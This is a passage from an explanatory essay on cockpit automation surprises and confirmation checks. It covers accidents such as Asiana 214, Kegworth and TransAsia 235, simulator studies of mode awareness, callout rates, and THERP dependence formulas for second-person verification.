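As at Nagoya, a relevant modification already existed. Boeing had written software that kept the skipped waypoints on the display, but the airline had not installed it on this aircraft. Aeronautica Civil wanted the FAA to require such changes where necessary, make database names match those on charts, and ensure that pilots understood the computer's logic before they qualified. The US accident investigator, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), asked the FAA to consider speedbrakes that retract automatically when a pilot commands high power,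 and to require them on new designs to help aircraft escape terrain.

### San Francisco, 2013: an autothrottle on HOLD

On 6 July 2013, an Asiana Airlines Boeing 777 hit a sea wall at the edge of San Francisco airport. Three of the 307 people on board died and 49 were seriously injured, according to the NTSB's *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall* (2014). The pilots were flying a visual approach, judging their path by eye. An instructor was monitoring the pilot who flew the aircraft.

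The aircraft was too high, and the pilot flying wanted to descend. According to the NTSB's slide presentation *Operational Factors*, the pilot selected flight level change mode just before the instructor set the flaps, and did not call out the change. This mode flies towards the altitude set on the panel, and the aircraft began to climb. To counter the climb, the pilot disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. The autothrottle then switched to HOLD mode, leaving the levers at idle and no longer controlling the speed.

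The pilot had reacted sensibly to the unwanted climb, but lost automatic speed control as a side effect. The Los Angeles Times' *Asiana pilots failed to monitor airspeed and altitude, NTSB says* (2014) reports that the crew inadvertently shut off the automatic throttle, which is a fair summary but leaves out why the mistake was easy to miss. A pilot who switches an autothrottle off knows that they must now control the speed, but an autothrottle on HOLD is still on, so a pilot can easily assume that it is still controlling the speed.

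HOLD would have appeared on both pilots' annunciators, but the word is unhelpful because it could just as well mean that the system is holding the speed. The airspeed indicator showed much more clearly that the speed was falling.

The crew had several chances to catch the problem. Calling out the flight level change mode might have led the instructor to question the choice. AIN's *Asiana 214*, an aviation news article, describes the later chances. At 500 feet, the aircraft was descending at more than 1,000 feet per minute, and the instructor did not make the required callout. When the rate reached 1,500 feet per minute, the instructor said only "sink rate". The aircraft slowed to 15 knots below its reference landing speed and was still slowing.

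The NTSB attributed the accident partly to the "unintended deactivation of automatic airspeed control", poor monitoring of the speed and a late decision to go around, according to its probable cause statement, reproduced by the Flight Safety Foundation. It also listed as contributing factors the crew's fatigue and the complexity of the autothrottle and autopilot, which Boeing's documents and Asiana's training had described inadequately.

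Rosenkrans cites the NTSB's report on a DC-10 that stalled over Luxembourg in 1979. The captain may have pulled a speed knob while setting it, which would have changed the autothrottle's mode. That change would have made the autopilot drop its airspeed mode and hold a rate of climb instead. The aircraft could not sustain that rate at high altitude, and the autopilot kept raising the nose to maintain it.

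### What could a prompt have caught?

None of the investigators tested a confirmation prompt, so the entries below are judgements about designs that might have broken each chain of events.

| Accident | Confirmation prompt | Clearer display | Simpler or safer logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strasbourg | Useful only if it spelled out "3,300 feet per minute" | "-3300", which Airbus adopted | A separate control for angle and for rate |
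| Nagoya | Would stop the accidental go-around, but also delay a real one | A sound when the stabiliser keeps moving | An autopilot that disconnects when a pilot pushes hard |
| Cali | Useful only if it named Romeo and its distance | The same beacon names on the chart and in the computer | A computer that queries a waypoint far off the route |
| San Francisco | Might stop the climb, but not the loss of speed control that followed | A plain message that nothing is controlling the speed | An autothrottle that resumes control when the aircraft gets slow |

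Moving the GO lever away from the pilots' fingers would be a better protection against a slip like the one at Nagoya than a confirmation prompt. Pilots use the lever when they need to climb away from the ground immediately, and a prompt would delay every one of them to catch a rare mistake. Nagoya still looks like the best case for a prompt, since the first officer did not mean to command anything and would have been surprised by the question. Rosenkrans mentions another accidental input, in which a DC-9 first officer cleaned the autopilot panel with a wet wipe and knocked the aircraft out of altitude hold into a climb.

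A prompt saying "The autopilot will climb" could have appeared at a less urgent moment, when a pilot engaged the autopilots. It would have contradicted what the crew was trying to do, and they could have flown by hand while they read it. This seems the most promising place for a confirmation step in any of the four accidents. However, the crew had already read GO AROUND several times without working out how to leave that mode.

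At Strasbourg and Cali, a prompt would have helped only if its wording made the error clear, and the display could have shown the same words. A display reading "-3300" needs no extra key press and stays in view for the whole descent, whereas a prompt disappears as soon as someone answers it. A prompt can interrupt a pilot who is not looking at the display, but both crews had just accepted a different approach at short notice and were skipping existing checks.

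San Francisco is the weakest case for a confirmation step. The autothrottle changed to HOLD because the pilot moved the levers, and a pilot flying by hand near the ground can't reasonably be asked to confirm the change. An alert would suit this case better. A US government and industry safety team recommended something similar in 2003. According to Rosenkrans, the team wanted automation that tolerated errors or at least alerted pilots when a mode did not suit the aircraft's speed and height.

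Boeing researchers have proposed a more radical simplification, which would replace the roughly 25 autoflight modes of a typical airliner with seven. The new modes would have labels, such as CLIMB and LEFT TURN, that describe what the aircraft will do. CLIMB would have been a useful warning at San Francisco, where the pilot wanted to descend, and LEFT TURN might have led the crew at Cali to question the turn, since their airport was nearly straight ahead. The new labels would have helped less at Nagoya, where GO AROUND was already clear.

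Disconnecting the autopilot when a pilot pushes hard on the controls would probably have saved the aircraft at Nagoya, but this simpler logic can also cause accidents, because a pilot can push the controls unintentionally. In 1972, the crew of a Lockheed L-1011 near Miami inadvertently disconnected their autopilot while dealing with a landing-gear fault, according to the FAA's account of Strasbourg. They did not notice the slow descent that followed, and the aircraft crashed in the Everglades. If an autopilot disconnects easily, the crew depends heavily on the disconnect warning.

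## Do pilots verify mode changes as procedures require?

Pilots mostly don't verify mode changes as procedures require, at least in simulators. Airlines often train pilots to look at the flight mode annunciator after every mode change and then say the new mode aloud. In one experiment, airline crews did both in that order for about 6% of mode changes. Eye-tracking studies show that pilots can look at a wrong mode and do nothing about it, so following the procedure more faithfully would solve only part of the problem.

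### What surprises pilots

An automation surprise occurs when automation does something its operators did not expect, or fails to do what they expected. In 1986 and 1987, the researcher Earl Wiener asked volunteer Boeing 757 pilots whether this still happened to them. Among those with more than a year on the aircraft, about 55% agreed that it did, and about 20% agreed that there were modes and features they did not understand.

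Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, put the same two statements to Boeing 737-300 pilots at one airline. They sent out 887 questionnaires and received 135 replies. About two-thirds of the pilots who replied said that the automation still surprised them, and 45% said they did not understand some modes or features. These figures may be too high, because few pilots replied and those who had been surprised had more reason to answer.

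Nineteen of the pilots had flown another airliner with a "glass cockpit" (computer displays and a flight management system). Only 11% of them said there were modes they did not understand, compared with 54% of the pilots new to such aircraft. But 42% still reported surprises, compared with 72% of the newcomers. The group is small, but the gap between 11% and 42% suggests that pilots who feel they understand the automation can still be surprised by it.

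Sarter and Woods also asked pilots for descriptions, which are more useful than the percentages. Pilots sent 38 reports about the logic of vertical navigation, the modes that follow the programmed climb and descent, and another 28 about mode changes that nobody had commanded. Most often, the autopilot had switched out of vertical speed mode because the aircraft was getting too fast or too slow, and the rate of climb or descent could then change dramatically.

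In one report, a controller told the crew to level off at 29,000 feet instead of the planned 31,000, and the pilots did not update the cruise altitude in the computer. When the descent should have begun, the aircraft stayed level and slowed from 280 to 190 knots. By the time the pilots worked out why, they had passed the descent point. When they started down, the computer put the aircraft into a descent of 6,000 feet per minute to get back to the planned path, and the speed rose to the aircraft's limit.

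This crew discovered the problem from the aircraft's behavior. Woods and Sarter found that this is typical and that crews generally do not notice a misunderstanding from the displays. A pilot who learns of a mode change only when the aircraft misses its altitude has less time to correct it.

Sometimes an air traffic controller notices the effect of a mode change before the pilots do. Rosenkrans quotes a 2007 report from the captain of a Boeing 737-700 that flew through the wake of another aircraft during a turn. The flight director dropped out of the mode that was holding the selected heading. Neither pilot noticed, and the aircraft strayed about 70 degrees from its course before a controller corrected it.

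### What pilots could predict

Because surveys depend on what pilots remember and choose to report, Sarter and Woods also observed ten crews learning to fly the 737-300. Most pilots learned the routine procedures quickly, but late in the course they still had trouble explaining how the modes affected one another. For example, a pilot might correctly describe what the autothrottle does during a normal takeoff but fail to apply that knowledge to an aborted one.

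Sarter and Woods then tested 20 pilots in a 737-300 training simulator. Fourteen were experienced on the aircraft and six were finishing their training. Each flew for about an hour from Los Angeles to San Francisco, with an instructor in the other seat, and answered questions during quiet periods.

Fewer than six of the 20 pilots had difficulty with any routine task, such as changing the route. Unusual situations were much harder. Just before takeoff, the researchers asked the pilots how they would abandon the takeoff at 40 knots with the autothrottle on. Below 64 knots, this autothrottle keeps pushing the thrust levers forward, so a pilot who pulls them back must also disconnect it. Sixteen pilots left out that step. Three of the 16 realised they had missed the step when asked directly about the autothrottle. Two others said they would hold the levers back by hand, just in case.

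The researchers also asked pilots how to leave the approach mode after the autopilot had locked on to the radio beams for landing. A pilot might need to do this at once if a controller ordered a turn to avoid another aircraft. Seven pilots knew no way to do it, and seven others suggested at least one method that would not work. Many of the wrong answers were reasonable guesses, such as pressing the approach button again. The crew at Nagoya had a similar problem in 1994, when they could not work out how to leave go-around mode.

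Many of these results show what pilots could explain, and skilled people can often do things they can't explain. But a pilot who has rarely or never abandoned a takeoff at 40 knots can't rely on habit, and would need explicit knowledge.

During the final descent, the researchers switched off the glideslope, the radio beam that marks the correct descent path. Its pointer and the flight director's steering bars disappeared from the display, but some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking directly at it. As with the altitude mode that disarmed itself in Palmer's study, they had to notice that something was missing.

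Seven pilots, including five of the six still in training, also entered a new target at least once without engaging the mode that would use it. They had not pressed a mode button, so a prompt to confirm the mode would not have appeared. A reminder that no active mode was using the new target would have been more useful.

Rosenkrans mentions a 1995 simulator experiment in which researchers changed the vertical mode without a command from the pilots. The annunciator displayed every change normally, but 11 of the 12 pilots deviated significantly from their intended flight path.

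### Where pilots looked

None of this shows whether the pilots had failed to look at the annunciator or had looked and not understood it. Boeing, NASA and the University of Illinois ran another simulator study to find out. *What's it doing now?* (Mumaw, 2000), a presentation by a Boeing researcher, describes its design. The participants were ten captains and ten first officers from two US airlines who flew only the Boeing 747-400. Each made a one-hour flight from San Francisco to Los Angeles in a simulator that did not move. They used their airlines' checklists and procedures while an eye tracker recorded where they looked.

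The researchers built problems into the flight. A late runway change deleted the takeoff speeds and left a gap in the programmed route. Controllers took the aircraft off its route, so the pilot had to get the navigation modes working again. The glideslope failed near the end. Three times, the researchers made the annunciator display a mode that was wrong for that part of the flight and left it displayed for several minutes.

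*Analysis of Pilot Monitoring Skills and a Review of Training Effectiveness* (Mumaw, Billman and Feary, 2020) reports the results. The 747-400 draws a green box around a new mode for ten seconds, much as the FAA's guidance later recommended. The researchers counted a change as missed if the pilot had not looked at it within 20 seconds, twice as long as the box lasted.

| Kind of mode change | Not looked at within 20 seconds |
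|---|---|
| Selected by the pilot | 34% |
| Automatic and expected | 31% |
| Automatic and less expected | 40% |

The figure is highest for the changes that pilots most needed to see. The differences are modest and come from only 20 pilots, but the table contains no evidence that the green box drew pilots' attention to changes they weren't expecting.

Pilots who did look rarely reacted to a wrong mode. Eleven pilots looked at the first false mode, and ten looked at each of the other two. A pilot said the mode was wrong in only one of these 31 cases. Mumaw and colleagues suggest that the pilots either did not take in what they saw or did not understand what the mode meant. Some pilots may instead have noticed the odd label but trusted the aircraft, which was still flying as it should because only the display had changed.

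That third explanation can't account for another part of the study, in which the wrong mode was real. During the cruise, the researchers put the aircraft into a mode called VNAV ALT, which holds the present altitude. The aircraft had to be in VNAV PTH, which follows the programmed path, to start descending automatically at the planned point. Only four of the 20 pilots made sure it was in that mode in time. Of the other 16, nine had looked at the words VNAV ALT and taken no action. The remaining seven either never looked or had gaps in their eye-tracking data. Mumaw and Billman add in *Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness* that many of the pilots were surprised when the aircraft did not descend, and did not understand why.

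These nine pilots would probably have accepted "VNAV ALT" if they had been required to confirm it. The message "The aircraft will not descend by itself" would have been more likely to alert them, because it states the consequence they had failed to work out.

In 2004, Boeing researchers wrote that 30 to 40% of the mode changes highlighted by the green box "go undetected", according to Rosenkrans. Because Mumaw was one of those researchers and the range nearly matches the figures above, it probably comes from the same 20 pilots and shouldn't count as separate confirmation. The eye tracker measured where pilots looked, which is not quite the same as what they detected, since a pilot may notice a change out of the corner of an eye or look at it while thinking about something else.

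Mumaw and Billman illustrate the second case with the crash of Spanair flight 5022. The crew visually checked the flaps but did not notice that they were not set for takeoff. In a laboratory experiment, almost half the people watching for one kind of action in a video did not notice a person in a gorilla suit walk through it. An eye tracker might have shown all of them looking in the right place.

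The 747-400 study is also limited because the person in the second seat was working with the experimenters, so the results describe one pilot's attention and not what a normal crew of two would have caught.

### Whether callouts follow a look

Mumaw and colleagues summarise an experiment by Björklund, Alfredson and Dekker in which six full crews each flew a Boeing 737 simulator from Amsterdam to London twice, changing roles between flights. The policy required pilots to notice each mode change, check it on the annunciator and then call it out so that both pilots knew. The 12 flights included 521 mode changes.

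| What the crew did | Mode changes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Called out the mode after looking at it | 32 | 6% |
| Called out the mode before looking at it | 114 | 22% |
| Mentioned the change in some other way | 44 | 8% |
| Said nothing about it | 331 | 64% |

The eye tracker produced usable data for only 418 of the changes, so the 6% may be slightly too low. For 40% of those 418, the crew did not look at the new mode within 20 seconds. That is close to the result for the 747-400, which came from different pilots.

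Pilots most often make no callout, but some make one before looking at the annunciator. They may name a mode because they have just pressed its button, or announce a level-off because they know it is due. Such a callout lets the other pilot know what to expect, but it is based on the speaker's intention, so it will sound right even if the aircraft has done something else. At Nagoya, a pilot making a callout this way would have announced "land" while the annunciator displayed GO AROUND.

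An article in AeroSafety World (2010) describes similar lapses in the use of checklists. Many airlines have pilots set the controls from memory and then verify the settings with a checklist. Of 194 recorded deviations from checklist procedure, 48 were errors in this two-step method, and often pilots skipped the first step and relied on the checklist alone. The article explains that many people find it hard to make themselves check something carefully twice in a short time.

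Most missed mode changes do no harm, because most are changes the pilots wanted. In another study that Mumaw and colleagues review, 12 crews flew an approach and an unexpected go-around. Some pilots went more than 30 seconds without looking at one of their main instruments, and the researchers found no overall effect on how well they flew. A crew that ignores a routine level-off may be using its attention sensibly, but it can't know in advance which mode change will be the wrong one.

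### Poor monitoring, poor knowledge or poor displays?

Regulators have often blamed poor monitoring. The British CAA's *Flight Crew Reliance on Automation* (2004) concluded that dependence on automation leads crews to accept what the aircraft is doing without monitoring it properly. Rosenkrans reports that in 1998 the US airlines' trade association advised pilots to scan the annunciator deliberately, and not only to confirm a mode they had just selected, because so many mode changes happen without their action.

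This advice is correct, but people can't follow it for long. Mumaw and Billman cite research showing that performance on a watching task can decline within 15 minutes. Casner and Schooler (2015) investigated missed callouts and found that pilots' minds also wander, although pilots seem able to suppress this for a short period that they know is important. They also point out that none of the four pilots in the cockpit at San Francisco noticed the falling airspeed, which was in plain view. Telling pilots to watch more carefully after an accident like that is unlikely to be enough.

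Mumaw put more weight on what pilots knew about the automation. Courses for pilots moving to glass cockpits taught them how to work the automation, but little about why a mode existed or when to use it. Airlines expected pilots to learn the rest on the job, where they often had no mentor and the automation could seem inconsistent. Pilots learned a small set of procedures that worked, but had no framework for reasoning about anything else. Boeing's researchers found, for instance, that some pilots wrongly believed the vertical navigation modes always take their target altitude from the programmed route.

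Pilots need knowledge to decide when to look at the annunciator, as well as to understand what it shows. Knowledge can't help a pilot who never looks, and pilots didn't look at about a third of the mode changes, but they seem to check the annunciator when they expect new information from it. In the studies that Mumaw and colleagues compare, pilots flying an approach on autopilot spent between 2 and 5% of their time looking at it. Both pilots spent 16% of their time looking at it during a go-around in an Airbus A320, when several modes change at once and the pilots know it.

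Woods and Sarter describe automation surprises as failures of coordination between pilots and automation, not the fault of either alone. Automation contributes when it acts unprompted and gives little feedback. Better training can make up for this only to a point. One training manager told them, "They're building a system that takes more time than we have for training people." Automation also tends to create extra work for the crew when something has already gone wrong and they are least able to take it on.

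Some designers told Woods and Sarter that the system had performed as designed and that the crews' behaviour was erratic. Others said they had only supplied what the customer asked for, or had wanted to go further but had to stay compatible with an earlier design. Woods and Sarter accept that such constraints are real, but they reject the idea that an accident must be the fault of either the person or the equipment, since a pilot's performance depends on the equipment.

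None of these explanations accounts for the experimental results alone. Poor monitoring can explain the mode changes that nobody looked at, but not the nine pilots who read VNAV ALT and carried on. Better training or a clearer label could have helped them, and the study can't show which would have worked better. The vanishing glideslope is the best evidence against the display, because even pilots watching the right instrument took minutes to notice.

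Dekker, who took part in the callout study, objects to explaining accidents by a "loss of awareness". Saying that a crew crashed because it had lost awareness of the mode only repeats that the crew did not know the mode. Using the phrase means comparing what the crew knew with what investigators learned afterwards, and it does not explain why the crew's actions made sense to them at the time. Woods and Sarter make the related point that once reviewers know how a flight ended, they can easily pick out the one critical reading and ask how anybody could have missed it.

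This is a fair criticism of many accident reports. It applies less to the simulator studies, whose researchers decided beforehand what a pilot should notice and then recorded whether the pilot looked, spoke and acted. "Loss of awareness" can also be a starting point for asking what drew the crew's attention away. Mumaw and Billman describe an industry review of 18 accidents and incidents in which crews had lost track of what their aircraft was doing. In every one, the crew had first turned its attention away from the flight path, sometimes deliberately, to do something such as paperwork. The review also found fatigue, poor alerts and poor understanding of the automation among the causes.

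### New displays and new training

If pilots look at a mode's name without understanding what the mode will do, a display could show the effect instead. Rosenkrans reports that Boeing's proposed replacement for today's modes, which uses plain labels such as CLIMB, would also draw a "preview line" when a pilot enters a new target on the panel. The line would be similar to the dashed line that pilots already see before they execute a route change. *Augmented Visualization Cues on Primary Flight Display Facilitating Pilot's Monitoring Performance* (2020) also aimed to reduce mode confusion by changing the main display.

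Pilots can look at a new display more often and still make as many errors. Mumaw and Billman suggest that the best test of awareness is whether the pilot takes the right action. In the VNAV ALT case, that would mean counting how many pilots changed the mode before the descent point. With the existing display, four out of 20 did.

Even a display that passed such a test would spread slowly. A changed cockpit needs new certification and may need new training, and airlines want pilots to move between versions of the same aircraft without requalifying. Airliners also stay in service for decades. Mumaw therefore saw training as the short-term remedy and new displays as a slower one.

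In the United States, the Flight Deck Automation Working Group (2013), a joint body of government and industry, produced 29 findings and 18 recommendations on how crews use these systems. The FAA later paid for the NASA review by Mumaw and colleagues, who argue that airlines should train pilots to make sense of what they see, not just to scan the instruments in a set order. Their reading of the eye-tracking studies supports this, because no single pattern of looking was best. In one study, the pilots who flew an approach best spent more time than the others looking at the attitude indicator, which shows whether the aircraft is level, but in another, more time on that instrument was associated with worse decisions.

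In interviews with ten highly experienced pilots, Mumaw and colleagues found that skilled monitoring means comparing a display with a value the pilot already expects. One of their examples concerns the altimeter, which pilots must set to the local air pressure before landing. If the correct setting is 29.22 and a pilot enters 30.22, the aircraft will be about 1,000 feet lower than the altimeter shows. The wrong number looks normal, so reading it back or confirming it when prompted may not reveal the error.

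The remedy starts much earlier in the flight, when the crew checks the destination weather several times, notes whether the pressure is rising or falling, and writes down the setting they expect. When the controller gives them the setting, they compare it with the one they wrote down, and they ask the controller to confirm it if the number they entered is outside the expected range. This takes more work than answering a prompt, but it gives the pilots an expected value to check the number against.

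## How many errors does a second person's confirmation catch?

A second person catches far fewer errors than you would expect from multiplying two people's error rates. If each person makes the same error once in 100 attempts, it should get past both of them only once in 10,000. But in the simulator records that Kim and colleagues studied, a coworker started the recovery from only about 23% of unsafe acts. Some of those coworkers weren't making a formal check, which may catch more. In an experiment with students who supervised an automated aid, adding a second person made no measurable difference.

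### What the second person does

In a peer check, a nuclear operator points to a control, says what they are about to do and waits for a colleague to agree. The colleague then watches the action and speaks up if it goes wrong. This takes a few seconds and requires no paperwork. But the colleague has just heard what the operator intends and looks where the operator points, so they may never identify the control for themselves.

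Concurrent verification requires more of the second person. DOE (1993), a guide for the US Department of Energy's own facilities, defines it as a check in which the verifier independently observes or confirms the operation. In practice, both people work out from the procedure which component they need and agree on it before either touches it. This suits actions that would do immediate harm if done wrong, such as pulling a fuse that could shut down the reactor.

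In independent verification, a second person goes to a valve after the first has left and checks its position. DOE (1996) describes this as checking the position separately from the work that set it. The method suits valves in standby systems, where a wrong position does no harm until somebody needs the system. It would not have helped at Davis-Besse, where pressing the wrong buttons cut off the feedwater at once.

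Nuclear staff also use three-way communication for spoken instructions. The sender gives an instruction, the receiver repeats it, and the sender confirms or corrects it. An operator who hears "valve 15" instead of "valve 50" will repeat the wrong number, giving the sender a chance to correct it. But if the sender has chosen the wrong valve, an accurate repetition won't reveal the mistake.

Airline pilots cross-confirm before they move a control that could stop an engine. Details vary between airlines, but typically the pilot monitoring puts a hand on the thrust lever of the failed engine and names it, for example "number two thrust lever". The lever moves only after the pilot flying has looked at it and the engine instruments and answered "confirmed". The pilots repeat the exchange for the fuel cutoff switch or lever, and then for the fire handle, which isolates the engine from the aircraft's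 fuel and hydraulics. This order makes sense because pulling back a thrust lever is much easier to reverse than pulling a fire handle.

All of these checks are procedures. The valve, fuse or lever will move whether or not anybody has agreed.

### Why two checks are worth less than their product

The case for a second check usually rests on the idea that two people rarely make the same mistake. DOE states it carefully, saying that two operators are unlikely to make the same mistake "independently". A great deal depends on that word. The probability that both people fail is

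$$P(\text{both fail}) = P(\text{first fails}) \times P(\text{second fails, given that the first has failed}).$$

The last term equals the second person's ordinary error rate only if the two people's errors are independent. Often they aren't, even when the two never speak. Suppose one valve in 50 has a confusing label, anyone who meets such a label gets it wrong half the time, and nobody errs on the other valves. Each person then errs on 1% of valves. Multiplying the two rates gives one double error in 10,000 valves, but the true figure is one in 200, because both people's errors occur only on the confusingly labeled valves. Once the first person has erred, the second has a 50% chance of erring too.

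Analysts of nuclear risk have long adjusted for this. *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (Swain and Guttmann, 1980; final version 1983) sets out a method called THERP, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction. An analyst judges how closely two tasks depend on each other, using factors such as how near they are in time and place and how closely their functions are related, and picks one of five levels. Each level has a formula for the probability that the second task fails after the first has failed. In the table, $k$ is the probability that the second person would fail if the two were independent. The numbers are for two people who would each fail once in 100 attempts alone.

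| Dependence | Formula | Chance that the checker misses the error | Errors that get past both, per 10,000 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | $k$ | 0.01 | 1 |
| Low | $(1+19k)/20$ | 0.06 | 6 |
| Moderate | $(1+6k)/7$ | 0.15 | 15 |
| High | $(1+k)/2$ | 0.5 | 50 |
| Complete | $1$ | 1 | 100 |

Even with low dependence between the two people, about six times as many errors get through as multiplying their error rates would predict. With high dependence, the second person catches only half of the first person's errors.

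The formulas also show that making the checker more careful helps little under moderate dependence. If training cut the checker's own failure rate from 0.01 to 0.001, the chance of missing an error would fall only from 0.151 to 0.144. Even with a failure rate of zero ($k = 0$), the checker would miss one error in seven. Moving from moderate to low dependence would cut the misses by more than half.

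The formulas don't account for the possibility that the first person may take less care because someone else is going to check. If that raised the first person's error rate from 1% to 2%, a highly dependent checker would halve it to 1%, so adding the checker would not reduce errors overall.

The levels are expert judgements, not measurements. *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* (Yang and Park, 2026) points out that the handbook documented no technical basis for them and recommended revising them as data came in. Analysts have nevertheless used them unchanged for more than four decades.

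Yang and Park rewrote the five formulas as one. If $a$ is the degree of dependence, from 0 to 1, then

$$P(\text{second fails, given that the first has failed}) = a + (1-a)k.$$

Setting $a$ to 1/20, 1/7 or 1/2 gives the handbook's low, moderate and high levels. An experimenter can also use the formula to estimate $a$ by counting how often both tasks fail. Yang and Park did this with errors that student operators made while raising a simulated reactor's power from 2 to 50%. For one pair of steps, five of 15 students failed the first and one of those five also failed the second, which gives a dependence of about 20%. For another pair, two students failed the first step and both failed the second, which gives 100%.

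Across the eight listed pairs of steps, the estimates run from 20 to 100%, well above the handbook's low level. But each estimate rests on one or two double failures. The list also contains only pairs with at least one double failure, and pairs with none would have had an estimate of zero. More importantly, the same student performed both steps. Errors by two people might be less closely linked than errors by one person, so these figures cannot replace the handbook's values for checkers.

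The handbook's final edition also directly estimates the probability that a checker misses somebody else's error. It suggests 0.1 for a routine check with a written list, 0.5 when one member of a two-person team reads out the steps and checks the other's work, and 0.001 when the checker's own safety depends on the state of the equipment. It counts no benefit from any checker after the second. These values are also expert judgements, but it is plausible that an electrician about to touch a cable checks that it is dead more carefully than somebody initialling a form would.

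The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission now has a more detailed model. Its analysts consider what two tasks have in common and also trace how the failure of one action changes the circumstances in which people take the next. This seems closer to what happens in accidents, where a wrong first step often changes the evidence that a checker would use.

### Two people watching the same automation

Linda Skitka, a psychologist at the University of Illinois at Chicago, tested whether a second person helps when an automated aid can be wrong. She describes the experiment in *Automation*, a report to NASA. Of the 144 students who took part, 48 worked alone and the rest worked in 48 pairs. In a simplified flying task on a computer, they used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching a map and several gauges. An automated aid told them when to respond to an event. The experimenters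 said that the aid was reliable but not perfect, and that the gauges and map were always right.

The aid failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions. On average, participants missed 1.85 of the unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the wrong instructions. Crew size had no significant effect on either number, nor did adding the word "Verify" to each instruction or telling participants in training that they must verify.

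One form of training did help. Experimenters told some participants that people tend to rely too much on automated aids, and described the two kinds of error this causes. These participants followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training. However, they missed as many unannounced events as everyone else.

These results don't show that co-pilots are useless, because the experiment was a hard test for the second person. Only the pilot could press the buttons, and the co-pilot had to help monitor while solving as many as 75 multiplication problems, a stand-in for a real co-pilot's other duties. The participants were students with only minutes of practice. Skitka reports only overall averages, not separate ones for pairs and individuals, so a modest benefit could have gone undetected.

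Still, an earlier experiment in the same programme suggests a possible cause. Eighty students each did a longer version of the task alone, half of them with the aid. On the six events that the aid failed to announce, students with the aid missed 2.44 on average, while those who had never had it missed only 0.18. Over the whole session, however, students with the aid did better, with about 89 correct responses out of 100 compared with 84. They had evidently come to rely on the aid to alert them to events. A second person who also relied on it would be likely to miss the same events as the first.

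People may also try less hard when they share a task, which psychologists call social loafing. Skitka cites research by Harkins and Szymanski in which groups of three made more than twice as many errors as people working alone when spotting brief flashes on a screen. Other experiments show that people can perform better when others are present, especially on familiar tasks, so a designer can't assume that a partner will help or hinder.

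A companion study at NASA found that crews of two professional pilots also relied too much on the automation, although it had no solo pilots to compare them with. A review of such experiments, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concludes that the bias affects experts as well as novices and teams as well as individuals, and that training cannot prevent it. The conclusion about training is compatible with Skitka's result if "prevent" means "eliminate".

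### Kegworth: both pilots agreed on the wrong engine

On 8 January 1989, a fan blade broke in the left engine of a British Midland Boeing 737-400 climbing out of London for Belfast. The aircraft shuddered and smoke entered the cockpit. The captain took over from the autopilot and asked which engine was causing the trouble. The first officer answered, "It's the le... it's the right one." The captain told him to throttle back the right engine.

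The shuddering stopped within a couple of seconds because the first officer had disconnected the autothrottle before closing the right throttle. The autothrottle had been feeding the damaged left engine more fuel to restore its power, and without it the engine settled down. To the pilots, the end of the shuddering looked like proof that the right engine had been at fault. The smoke began to clear as well.

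Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch reported in 1990 that the first officer shut down the right engine 2 minutes and 7 seconds after the vibration began. About 17 minutes later, on the final approach to East Midlands airport, the left engine lost power. The crew could not restart the right engine in time, and the aircraft hit a motorway embankment near Kegworth. Of the 126 people on board, 47 died.

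Both pilots took part in the decision, but the captain's agreement was hardly a second opinion. He had looked at the instruments without getting a clear picture from them, and accepted the first officer's answer, which the first officer had changed halfway through a word. The captain also thought the smoke pointed to the right engine, because of a belief about the air conditioning that was wrong for this version of the 737.

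Available evidence could have corrected the pilots. The left engine's vibration gauge had gone to the top of its scale, but it was a small dial on a new type of display, and the captain had learned on older aircraft to distrust vibration gauges. Passengers and three cabin crew had seen fire or sparks coming from the left engine, then heard the captain announce a problem with the right one. This puzzled some passengers, but nobody told the pilots.

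The crew also had time for such a check. The captain began to review the symptoms with the first officer, but a radio call interrupted them and they never finished. If a pilot had asked the cabin crew "Which side did you see the fire on?" without first mentioning the right engine, the answer would have come from people who didn't know what the pilots believed. It seems to me unfair to criticize the crew in hindsight for not asking, because they were busy arranging a diversion, but that question is a very good model for a confirmation check.

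### TransAsia 235: the second pilot had the right answer

On 4 February 2015, a TransAsia ATR 72, a twin-engine propeller aircraft, took off from Taipei's Songshan airport. At about 1,200 feet, a faulty signal made an automatic system feather the right-hand propeller, turning its blades edge-on to the air so it no longer pulled the aircraft. The pilots received a warning that engine 2 had failed.

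Within about five seconds of the warning, the captain who was flying said that they would pull back the throttle of engine 1, the healthy one. The pilot monitoring, also a captain, asked for a cross-check, went through the indications and correctly confirmed a flameout of engine 2. The flying pilot reduced power on engine 1 anyway, and 46 seconds after the warning the crew had cut off its fuel. The aircraft stalled, clipped a road viaduct and fell into the Keelung River about two minutes after the warning. Of the 58 people on board, 43 died.

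Taiwan's Aviation Safety Council found in its 2016 final report that the crew had acted without completing the procedure for identifying the failure. On the recording, the flying pilot realises shortly before the crash that they had pulled back the wrong throttle.

Here the second pilot judged independently enough to be right while the other was wrong, but had no power over the lever. Equal rank did not give the second pilot that power, and neither did naming the correct engine, since a pilot convinced that the fault is in engine 1 can hear "number two" without taking it in. Saying "Stop, you have the wrong engine" might have worked. Holding a hand behind the lever of engine 1 might also have worked, and would not have depended on the other pilot listening.

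Forty-six seconds is enough time to read a display that shows which engine has failed. The crew also had no need to shut an engine down so quickly, because the automatic system had already feathered the failed engine's propeller and an ATR can climb on one engine.

### Two crashes that investigators have not explained

News organisations have linked two more recent accidents to engine controls. The evidence is not yet good enough to show whether a second pilot's check failed in either.

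A Jeju Air Boeing 737 crashed at Muan in South Korea on 29 December 2024, killing 179 people. In July 2025, news reports citing the investigation said that the crew had shut down the less damaged of the two engines after hitting birds. The accident board has not yet published a final report confirming this. It missed its target of June 2026 and then hoped to publish by the end of the year (NewsTomato, *(단독)기약 없는 무안참사 보고서…사조위 위원장도 3개월째 공석*, 2026). Police were still waiting for its findings in late August (임, *불리한 규정 빼고 “규정 맞다”…무안공항 참사 국토부 7명 송치*, 2026). If the board confirms the shutdown, it will matter what each pilot could see and whether they cross-confirmed, but neither is publicly known.

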